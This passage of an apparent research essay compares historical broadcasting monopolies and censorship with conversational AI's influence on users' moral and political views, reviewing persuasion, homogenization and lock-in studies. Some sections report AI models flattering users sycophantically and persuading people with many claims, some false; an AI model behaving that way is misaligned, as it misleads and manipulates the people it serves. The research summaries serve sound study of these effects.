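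*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey that an East German institute conducted in the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall opened. The institute questioned 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the other districts surveyed.

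East Germans who watched West German television were about as loyal to the regime as those who didn't, but dissatisfied people may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used where people lived to estimate the effect of having access to it. They found that access made young East Germans *more* supportive of the regime. It raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by roughly 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale.

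Their explanation is that East Germans watched Western television mainly for entertainment. Viewers were 0.4 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with what they could do in their free time. A few hours of escape each evening seems to have made life under communism easier to bear, and this benefit outweighed any harm Western news did to the regime's standing.

Applications to leave the country show the same pattern. People could lose their jobs for applying, so an application is a more serious sign of discontent than a survey answer. In the Dresden district, counties without West German television averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. However, that comparison covers only 16 counties. Reception was also far from the only influence, since East Berlin had the second-highest application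 rate of the eight districts in the survey even though its residents could watch Western channels.

The East German leadership apparently noticed. When residents of the town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials asked the authorities to let it stay, reporting that people had become more positive about the regime and that everyone who had applied to leave the country had withdrawn the application. These officials had reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but in August 1988 the party's leaders legalized almost all private dishes.

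Later research found no evidence that West German television played an important role in mobilizing the East German protesters of 1989. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern reached this conclusion in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, and they warn against assuming that communication technologies play such a role elsewhere. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern's answer to its title question was also no.

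Bursztyn and Cantoni's *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* tests whether Western television affected what East Germans wanted to buy. After reunification, people who had been able to watch it spent no more in total than people who hadn't, though decades of seeing a much richer society might have made them want to. But they did spend more on the kinds of goods that West German television had advertised most. For each extra minute of daily advertising a category had received in the 1980s, they spent 1.5 percent more on it. The difference had vanished by 1998, when everyone had been seeing the same advertisements for years.

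These studies seriously weaken the belief that a monopoly collapses once people have access to other sources, because East Germany was supposed to be the best example of this. They don't show that outside information is harmless to a regime. The survey covered only young people, and it measured the combined effect of everything on the channels, not just political news. Comparing Dresden with Leipzig also misses any effect on the country as a whole, since viewers elsewhere could tell relatives in Dresden what they had seen. NTV, Russia's independent channel, took many votes from the government's party, but in a competitive election, where dissatisfied viewers could act on the news by voting.

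A foreign signal can also provoke a backlash. Bursztyn and Cantoni mention a study of Croatia, where people who could receive Serbian radio were more likely to vote for extreme Croatian nationalists.

### Pirates and licensed rivals

Parliament ended the BBC's television monopoly. In 1951 the Beveridge committee had recommended keeping it, but one member, the Conservative politician Selwyn Lloyd, refused to sign and wrote his own report in favour of competition. A Conservative government took up the idea. Reith, by then in the House of Lords, compared the arrival of commercial broadcasting to that of smallpox and the Black Death. ITV, a network of regional companies funded by advertising, began broadcasting in September 1955. By 1957 it had around 70 percent of the audience in homes that could receive both services.

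That figure measures what people preferred to watch and is weak evidence of what they valued. ITV was also not an ideological rival, since a public authority supervised it and the law required its news to be impartial. Britons now had two broadcasters, but both followed much the same standards of respectability.

The BBC kept its legal monopoly on radio until 1973, but it had never been able to keep foreign stations out. In the 1930s many listeners tuned in to Radio Luxembourg to escape Reith's solemn Sundays. In 1964 Radio Caroline began playing pop music from a ship anchored outside British waters, and other pirate stations soon followed. In 1967 Parliament made it a crime to supply these stations or advertise on them. Six weeks later the BBC opened its own pop station, Radio 1, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. Swedish public radio had likewise started a music service in 1961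 in response to a pirate ship. In both countries the pirates disappeared and the monopoly survived for a time, but only by giving listeners more of what they wanted.

Most monopolies elsewhere in Europe ended between the 1970s and the 1990s. Italy's constitutional court allowed private local stations in 1976, and Berlusconi built his networks from such stations. France and West Germany admitted private television in the mid-1980s. Denmark opened a second national television broadcaster in 1988, and Norway followed in 1992. Sweden's government had less choice, because on the last day of 1987 a commercial channel, TV3, began transmitting to Scandinavia by satellite from London. Sweden licensed its own commercial channel four years later.

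Governments had long defended broadcasting monopolies by arguing that there were too few frequencies to share. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument in a case about Austria, ruling that technical progress had made it obsolete and that the monopoly violated freedom of expression. The law opened these broadcasting markets, but cable and satellites had already made the old rules harder to justify and enforce.

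### Turning off the president

Hugo Chávez, president of Venezuela from 1999 to 2013, tried to recreate a monopoly temporarily. His government could order every broadcast channel, without warning, to carry the same live programme, which Venezuelans called a *cadena* (chain). By one count there were 1,731 *cadenas* between 1999 and June 2008, totalling more than 1,000 hours.

Knight and Tribin (2017), in *The Limits of Propaganda*, used television ratings from 2006 and 2007 to see what viewers did when a *cadena* interrupted the news. Every broadcast channel had to show the *cadena*, so viewers could not avoid it by changing to another one. Audiences fell most on channels that supported the opposition, less on moderate channels and least on the government's own. The fall was steeper in homes with cable, because viewers there switched to cable channels, which did not have to carry the *cadena*.

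This evidence is convincing because people had chosen their channel before they knew that a *cadena* was coming. Chávez's reach was nearly total when each one began, but the viewers who stayed were disproportionately people who already agreed with him. Viewers without cable could also avoid him by turning off the television, though they then missed the news as well.

In May 2007 the Venezuelan government refused to renew the licence of RCTV, the largest opposition channel, and replaced it overnight with a state-run one. In *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, Knight and Tribin (2022) found that support for Chávez afterwards fell in places that could receive Globovision, the remaining opposition channel, relative to places that couldn't. They attribute this to viewers switching to outlets the government had not censored.

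### Access without demand

Venezuelans who changed channels already disliked what they were hearing, but people who have grown up with one source may not look for another. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving university students in Beijing free tools to bypass China's internet censorship. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and randomly assigned 1,400 students either to receive access or to stay behind the "Great Firewall", according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

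Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang also gave some of them temporary encouragement, including quizzes that paid for correct answers about foreign news coverage. These students kept reading such news after the encouragement ended. They had probably avoided it before because they didn't know its value, rather than out of a settled dislike.

Reading foreign news changed the students' views. According to the American Economic Association, they became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave the country. The study followed them for 18 months, so the changes were not just a passing reaction to a shocking article. Some may have learned which answers interested the researchers, but that does not explain as easily why students kept reading foreign news without being paid.

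The students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang put both findings into a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. Students at a leading university are more likely than most people to be curious about foreign news, so demand elsewhere in China may be lower still.

### What replaced the dominant broadcasters?

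For about three decades, three similar networks supplied most of what Americans watched on television, though none ever had a monopoly. Campante and Hojman (2013), in *Media and Polarization*, studied the effect of broadcast television, which reached different parts of the country at different times in the 1940s and 1950s. They found that its arrival made members of the House of Representatives less ideologically extreme, judging by their voting records.

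Politicians' votes are not the same as citizens' values, and Campante and Hojman consider two ways television could have affected those votes. It could have moved voters' opinions toward the centre, with politicians following, or it could have changed who voted without changing opinions. Television lowered turnout, and if it had mainly discouraged moderates from voting, politicians should have become more extreme. Because extremism fell along with turnout, Campante and Hojman think voters' opinions probably converged. Radio was also associated with less polarization, but with higher turnout, so it may have worked partly by bringing new people to the polls.

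In *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, Markus Prior (2007) argues that cable television made elections more polarized without changing many people's opinions. In the 1960s and 1970s, the three networks all showed news in the early evening. People who would have preferred a comedy often watched the news because nothing else was on, and they learned enough about politics to vote. Cable and then the internet gave them an alternative. People who preferred entertainment watched less news and voted less, while people who enjoyed news could watch it all day. Those who kept voting were more partisan on average, so elections became more polarized.

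A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 40 of 100 citizens are strong partisans who always vote and 60 are moderates, half of whom vote. Moderates then cast 30 of 70 votes, or 43 percent. If cable halves the moderates' turnout, they cast 15 of 55 votes, or 27 percent. Citizens' values are as varied as before, but voters' values are more varied, so anyone who studied only election results would conclude that the country had split.

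Prior also argues that broadcast television had brought less educated people into politics, which seems to conflict with the finding that its arrival lowered turnout. Both could be true if television narrowed the turnout gap between more and less educated voters while lowering turnout overall. His account of cable is also incomplete, since Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news changed its viewers' politics. But news channels had small audiences compared with entertainment, so for most Americans the end of the networks' dominance probably meant hearing less about politics from any source.

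## Do AI models change the moral views of the people who talk to them?

The evidence on AI comes mostly from experiments, because researchers can easily assign people at random to talk to an AI model. Nobody could have assigned East Germans at random to watch West German television. The AI experiments therefore leave less doubt about cause and effect than studies based on maps of radio signals do. Their weakness is that most consist of a single conversation, whereas schooling shapes a pupil's values over years.

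The first experiments on moral advice were shorter still. In 2022 and 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that advice from an AI swayed people's moral judgments about as much as advice from a human. Later studies differ on whether the AI has to give reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that reasons made no difference. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that advice with reasons had about as much influence as social pressure from other people, and that unexplained advice had less. But a judgment made right after hearing advice is weak evidence that someone's principles have changed.

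### Two AI models with opposite moral theories

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues tested whether such changes last. They built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from rules that make some acts wrong regardless of their consequences, and the other argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall.

First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and judged it again. These discussions averaged 49 exchanges per person. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again.

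In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to a better outcome overall, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm outweighs the benefit, so the act is wrong under both theories. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives separate scores for rules and consequences. Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 90 percent of the cases where the theories agree and 40 percent of those where they conflict. The method assumes that this person judges by consequences with probability U and otherwise follows the rule against harm with probability D. Where the theories agree, either way of judging leads to rejection, so U + (1 − U)D = 0.9. Where they conflict, only following the rule does, so (1 − U)D = 0.4. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = 0.5, so D = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

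The table shows the average scores, which Lyu and colleagues put on a standardized scale.

| Score | AI model | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | Consequence-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Consequence-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Lyu and colleagues express the difference between the groups as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Just after the discussions, the groups' average scores for rules were 0.90 apart and the standard deviation was about 1, so d was 0.90. For consequences, d was 0.98. Two weeks later, d was 0.53 for rules and 0.73 for consequences. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the rule-based group would score higher for rules than a randomly chosen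 person from the other group 74 percent of the time just after the discussions and 65 percent of the time two weeks later. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

### How deep was the change?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments rather than just going along with them. The two-week result is some evidence for this, since participants were alone by then. But they were judging the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so someone who remembered deciding that an act was wrong could repeat that answer without having changed any general principle. Dilemmas that nobody had discussed would have been a better test.

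The effect also faded faster than the paper's "only slight decay" suggests. Over two weeks, the gap between the groups shrank by about two fifths for rules and a quarter for consequences.

Each model also argued from a single moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. Ordinary assistants have leanings, but their makers don't usually instruct them to do this. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a company could influence its users' moral judgments than of how ordinary assistants influence them now.

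In a second experiment, 274 Americans either discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or judged them alone, then rated 11 policies, from free choice on abortion to the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based model strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less favourable to ten of the policies and less willing to vote for each of the 11. The consequence-based model had no comparable effect for any policy.

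These are indirect effects, calculated by multiplying the AI's effect on attachment to rules by the strength of the link between that attachment and each policy view. For abortion, the result was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The estimate of the AI's effect on attachment to rules comes from random assignment, but the link between that attachment and policy views is only a correlation. A religious participant might be strict about rules and also oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the AI. An indirect effect can also appear when the groups' actual policy ratings don't differ, because something else offsets it. The figures therefore don't establish that talking to the rule-based model turned people against the policies.

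### Persuasion by volume of facts

Much larger experiments have studied political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

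Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. The developer's training mattered more than tailoring, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved people. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

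*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people. The AI shifted people's agreement by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance. Coaching from the AI raised the debaters' figure only to 9.7. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

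These results suggest that AI persuades people mainly by telling them many things they hadn't heard, some of them false. A shift in political opinion is not necessarily a shift in values, because people can change their minds about a policy just from hearing new claims.

Talking to the AI also changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

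*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiments on voters. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, people talked to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. These conversations had larger effects than typical video advertisements. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters both moved toward the opposing candidate after talking to a model that supported that candidate. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects could be different in an ordinary campaign.

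### How quickly the effects fade

Several of these teams questioned participants again later. The table compares how much of each effect was left.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, moral dilemmas | 2 weeks | 59–74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* | Over a month | About a third |
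| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, possibly none |

By the last follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 percent of its original size. If people kept only two fifths of the effect each month, about 1 percent would remain after five months, so what remains after the first weeks seems to fade more slowly. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

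A person who consults an AI model every day may be influenced again before the last effect has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect, and the researchers name this as a question for future research. They also cite research in which chatbots shifted political views without being told to persuade. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which was closer to ordinary use, the shift in average values had largely faded by the next dilemma.

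### Do different models give the same answers?

A small influence could still matter for a whole society if every model influenced people in the same direction, because switching models would not help people avoid it. *Growth First, Care Second?* tested whether models lean the same way, using 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and relationships. GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek each chose between two options, such as staying in a small town or moving to a city. All three chose exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection more often than the reverse, and this held in nearly every forum. But the study did not measure what people would have chosen, so it can't show whether the models' advice differs from a friend's.

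Models also resemble one another when they answer open-ended questions instead of choosing from set options. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in AI output, describes a finding called the "Artificial Hivemind". Asked the same question several times, a model keeps returning to the same few ideas, and independently developed models return to similar ones. However, the earlier comparison of models' moral foundations found differences between companies' models.

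The language of the question also matters. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral dilemmas to 13 models in six languages and found that the verdicts often differed by language. They also measured how accurately the verdicts matched those of native speakers, with 1 as a perfect score. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. So a Hindi speaker may get a different answer from an English speaker, but not because the models have adapted to Hindi speakers' views.

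The reasoning varied less across languages than the verdicts did. When Farid and colleagues analyzed one model's explanations, arguments from consequences were the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where arguments from duty were the most common. Another AI model classified the explanations, and an expert checked only 40 of them.

### Have people become more alike?

All of the evidence above concerns what models write. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on language, perspective and reasoning, and warn that reliance on the same models could make people think alike. Their evidence about people is strongest for writing style, which has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers as AI use has spread. But some of those writers probably pasted in AI-written text, which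 makes the texts more alike without changing anyone's mind. On perspectives, most of the studies they cite measured the opinions of models, not of their users.

Experiments on writing with AI come closer to answering this question. Dhingra cites one in which people who used an AI model to brainstorm produced ideas that were more alike. In another, essays written with a model trained to follow human preferences were less varied than essays written with an untuned model. Both experiments measured what people produced with the AI's help, not what they believed afterwards.

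Direct evidence about values is scarce and mixed. Rahman and colleagues found tentative signs of convergence. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether people's views became more alike, but their standard deviations allow a rough check. Among people who talked to the rule-based model, the standard deviation of scores for rules was 0.87 beforehand, 0.84 just afterwards and 0.94 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the consequence-based model, the standard deviation of scores for consequences rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and then to 1.05. Each group moved toward its model's theory, but its members still disagreed about as much as before, or more. These figures are imprecise because each group had only about sixty people.

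The results on voters suggest that AI models could also make voters' views more alike, even if the average doesn't change, by moving Harris's voters toward Trump and Trump's voters toward Harris. In those experiments, however, the researchers decided which model people talked to. If people choose models that already agree with them, their views might move further apart, as those of American cable news viewers did.

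### The lock-in hypothesis

AI models also learn from people, so an opinion that a model spreads can return to it as training data. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock a whole population into a false belief.

In the paper's mathematical model, one AI and its users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making imperfect measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and users treat the AI's answer as further evidence, with a weight of λ₂. Users wrongly assume that this answer is independent. It already contains their beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice.

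If N is the number of users plus the AI, there are N − 1 users. Their confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁ on its way to the AI and by λ₂ on its way back. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies it by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

The outcome depends on whether this value is above or below 1. With 100 users and weights of 0.05, it is 0.25, so the recycled confidence stays small and the users' own measurements eventually lead them to the truth. With weights of 0.2, it is 4. Recycled confidence then grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so errors in the earliest measurements are never corrected and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

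Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition because, with 100 users, the weights need to be only just over 0.1. But it is weak only if the AI treats every extra user as extra evidence. If the AI instead averaged users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the number of users would cancel out, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

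The model is also more about error than variety of views. Its users all measure the same quantity, so they end up agreeing whether or not the loop misleads them. Questions of value may have no such quantity to measure, and people keep encountering different reasons because they lead different lives.

In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 agents repeatedly consult an authority that summarized the agents' own opinions. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for the young, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, a small OpenAI model played both the agents and the authority, so the result may reflect how that model responds to instructions more than how people form beliefs.

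The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They also examined three dates when the WildChat site switched to a newer version of a model, which might have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three.

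Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users to check that the loss of variety wasn't just because different people had started using the site. All six of their measures pointed to a loss after new versions arrived, but only two of the drops were clearly different from zero. They describe the evidence as early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

The measure also tracks what people wrote about rather than what they believed. Users who learned that a model was good at certain tasks might ask it a narrower range of questions without changing any of their opinions. The hypothesis also requires that the new versions had learned from beliefs that earlier versions had changed, and the data don't show this. Qiu and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which a browser extension would alter a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

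## How does a conversational AI model differ from a canon, a school or a broadcaster?

Every pupil who received China's new politics textbooks read the same sentences about democracy, but two people who ask ChatGPT about democracy usually read different ones, because the model generates each answer for the person who asked. Whether this protects the variety of people's values depends on what differs between the answers.

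### Answers written for one person

An AI model's answers can differ in wording and still promote the same values. Someone who asks about leaving a small town and someone who asks about ending a friendship may get answers with no sentence in common, yet both may be advised to put their own growth first. A good teacher similarly explains a rule differently to each pupil so that all of them accept it. In the experiments on political persuasion, tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive. For now, answering people one at a time seems to make homogenization neither much more nor much less likely.

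It matters more if the model adapts its position to the user's, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one form, "premature moral endorsement", in which the model approves a user's moral stance to please them instead of engaging with its difficulty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the cases where human readers had not.

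The averaging model shows what sycophancy would do to variety. Suppose the AI has its own position s but moves a fraction k of the way toward the user's opinion x before it answers. Its answer is then (1 − k)s + kx, and a user who moves a fraction w of the way toward that answer ends up at

x(next) = [1 − w(1 − k)]x + w(1 − k)s

This is the original formula with w(1 − k) in place of w. With w = 0.05 and k = 0.8, the effective weight is 0.01, so the gap between two users' opinions takes 69 periods to halve instead of 13.5. At k = 1, the AI repeats the user's opinion and no one's opinion changes. If the AI returns a stronger version of what the user said (k above 1), the weight becomes negative and users' opinions move further apart.

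Sycophancy therefore makes homogenization less likely, though in an undesirable way. Nobody seems to have measured k for questions of value, and the Reddit posts concern users' own conduct, where flattery is most likely. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, on average across 30 tasks, chatbots agreed with users and flattered them, but it found no substantial increase over time.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which neutral models changed a group's opinions least and models personalized to each user's profile changed them most, whether or not they agreed with the user. This conflicts with the formula, which predicts that a model that agrees with a user won't change the user's opinions. Agreement may make people surer of themselves or more extreme, which the formula leaves out, but simulated users are weak evidence either way.

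### Private conversations that the user starts

Radio listeners knew that their neighbours had heard the same programme. The reconciliation radio drama in Rwanda worked largely by changing what people thought others accepted. An AI conversation has no audience, so it probably does less to make people conform outwardly. It also lets people ask things they would be ashamed to ask a priest or a teacher, at least where the authorities can't read the records.

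But privacy also hides a model's leanings from people who might object to them. French parents in 1882 could read the civics textbook and object to a particular page. Parents today can't see what a model has told other people's children, and if two friends get different answers, the difference may be due to chance. Detecting a consistent leaning usually takes a researcher with thousands of test questions. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents put more effort into teaching their values when those values are becoming less common, which they can do only if they notice the decline. Private use therefore makes people less likely to feign agreement, but it also makes an unnoticed shift in their real beliefs more likely.

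People can also spread what they read in private through what they write. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network in which 60 percent of users let an AI rework what they express. In the simulation, the long-run average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and it moved most when opinion was nearly balanced and the AI favoured the minority side.

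A school chooses what its pupils hear about, whereas users mostly choose what they discuss with an AI model. People who never ask about politics will get few political answers, which limits homogenization. Similarly, Beijing students with free access to foreign news did not look for it. But people who ask for help with a cover letter or a quarrel don't expect a lesson in values, so they have less reason to be on guard than someone listening to a government station. Brazil's soap operas also reached viewers who weren't looking for a message.

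### One interpreter, which its maker can change overnight

A closed canon gave Christians a fixed text, but they still drew opposite conclusions about slavery because different preachers interpreted it. Anyone who doubts or misunderstands an AI model's answer can ask the same model to explain it at any time, so a billion people can have the same interpreter. This makes their values more likely to converge, but how much more likely depends on how consistent the model is, and models' moral judgments vary with the language of the question.

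The model's maker can also change it for everyone at once. The publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had to ask subscribers to cut out Beria's biography with a razor blade. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, then withdrew it within days without users having to do anything.

Frequent changes to an AI model's values make it harder for any particular value to last, but they don't make people more varied. In the averaging model, the gap between two listeners shrinks at the same rate whether or not the source's values change. A company that revised its AI model's values every year could keep its users similar to one another while their beliefs kept changing.

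### A billion users, but how much of their attention?

OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. That is about one person in seven worldwide. The count had passed 1 billion in August. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that OpenAI still put the figure at over 1.2 billion in early December, and that more than 100 million of these users paid.

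OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. It did not explain where its Google figure came from or which period and countries the figure covered. The company Ahrefs had estimated the ratio at about 12 percent from mid-2025 data.

Attention share is much harder to establish than reach. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI across six countries rose from 18 to 34 percent between 2024 and 2025, but most users were occasional. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 2 percent of American adults often got news from chatbots and 7 percent sometimes did. Nobody has published a good estimate of AI's share of a country's political information. If it were a hypothetical 5 percent, Prat's index would be 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and AI could at most reverse an election defeat of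 52.6 to 47.4. People may also rely on AI more for personal advice than for news.

### How concentrated are AI answers?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each supplier's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. A single supplier scores 100², or 10,000. Four suppliers with equal shares score 4 × 25², or 2,500. If their shares are instead 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the score rises to 3,000, because squaring gives larger shares more weight.

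In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen applied the index to the news brands that AI tools cite. He used data from a British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), which had put 100 invented news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. He compared the results with 2017 values for British television viewing, weekly newspaper circulation and several ways of reaching news online. He concludes that AI answers concentrate attention on a few brands far more than other forms of access do. A related French study also found values around 2,000, the level he gives for a highly concentrated market.

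Nielsen acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what real people read, while the AI figures come from test questions. A citation under an answer also gets less attention than an evening of television, so an index of citations can't show that AI influences its users more than a broadcaster influenced its audience.

The tools also favour different brands. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the BBC, Britain's most popular news source, was missing entirely from ChatGPT and Gemini, while Perplexity cited it widely. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports that on average 34 percent of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single brand, which adds 34², or 1,156, to the index. Suppose two tools each give 34 percent of their citations to a different brand and never cite the other's favourite. If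 the public splits evenly between the tools, each favourite gets 17 percent of all citations, and together they add only 578. A population can therefore hear from more varied sources than any one of its members does.

The public doesn't split evenly, though. OpenAI said in early 2026 that people spent four times as long with ChatGPT as with all other AI apps combined, which would be 80 percent of the total. At that split, the two favourites would add about 786. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had four times the usage time of the next largest app. Both statements can be true only if that app accounts for nearly all the rest.

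*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) measures concentration using estimates of the visits that AI platforms sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. The HHI ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, compared with 57 for ordinary search. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sites that would produce the same score: about 60 for Grok, 21 for Perplexity and 175 for search. These scores are far below Nielsen's 2,000 mark partly because they cover thousands of sites, including academic journals and foundations, and count visits instead of citations. They also leave out people who read an answer without clicking a link.

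In Zhou and colleagues' data, visits from AI platforms were more concentrated than visits from search, but they went to sites with better ratings for factual accuracy. However, publishers can block AI companies' programs from their pages, and large, reliable publishers do so most. When a publisher blocked Perplexity, its visits from Perplexity fell by 46 to 48 percent, and those visits went mainly to other large publishers.

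### Do rival models offer different values?

Several large companies compete to supply AI models. CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion users later than it had hoped because of competition. In the averaging model, rivals preserve variety if they pull in different directions and different people use them. But most larger models lean slightly left, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). The politics of the news sites that AI platforms send readers to differ slightly between platforms. On Zhou and colleagues' scale from −10 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), the sites averaged −0.41 for Perplexity and −0.72 for Claude.

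On everyday moral questions, the models look more alike. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had ten leading models choose between values in 3,000 real dilemmas. The rates at which any two models chose each of ten values correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, while the 47 people in the study varied widely. This probably exaggerates the difference between models and people, because averaging over thousands of answers removes chance variation that remains in one person's smaller set. The models' averages also closely matched the human average. A source whose values match the average could draw people with outlying values toward the middle without changing the population's average.

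*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) finds a much smaller gap between how often models agree with one another and how often people do. Leading models agreed on moral verdicts 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 88.1 percent for people who judged the same cases. But the models justified their verdicts on different moral grounds than people did.

Competition between American and Chinese companies has not produced obviously different moral outlooks either. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models from nine providers choose between acts that involved different moral concerns. Eight models chose acts involving authority most often, the other two chose acts involving loyalty most often, and all ten chose acts involving sanctity least often. The preferences were mild, since the average ratings imply that models would choose authority over sanctity about 57 percent of the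 time. They conflict with the earlier finding that most models put care and fairness above authority and loyalty. So tests of this kind have found that models resemble one another, but have given different results for which values they share.

The claim that models converge on the same ideas in open-ended writing is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) finds that 20 to 32 percent of answers to the same prompt exceed that threshold even when they express different ideas. Models' answers exceeded it two to three times as often as that, so some of the convergence may be real. The paper also shows that changing the instructions reliably makes answers more varied.

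### AI in schools, and who decides what it may say

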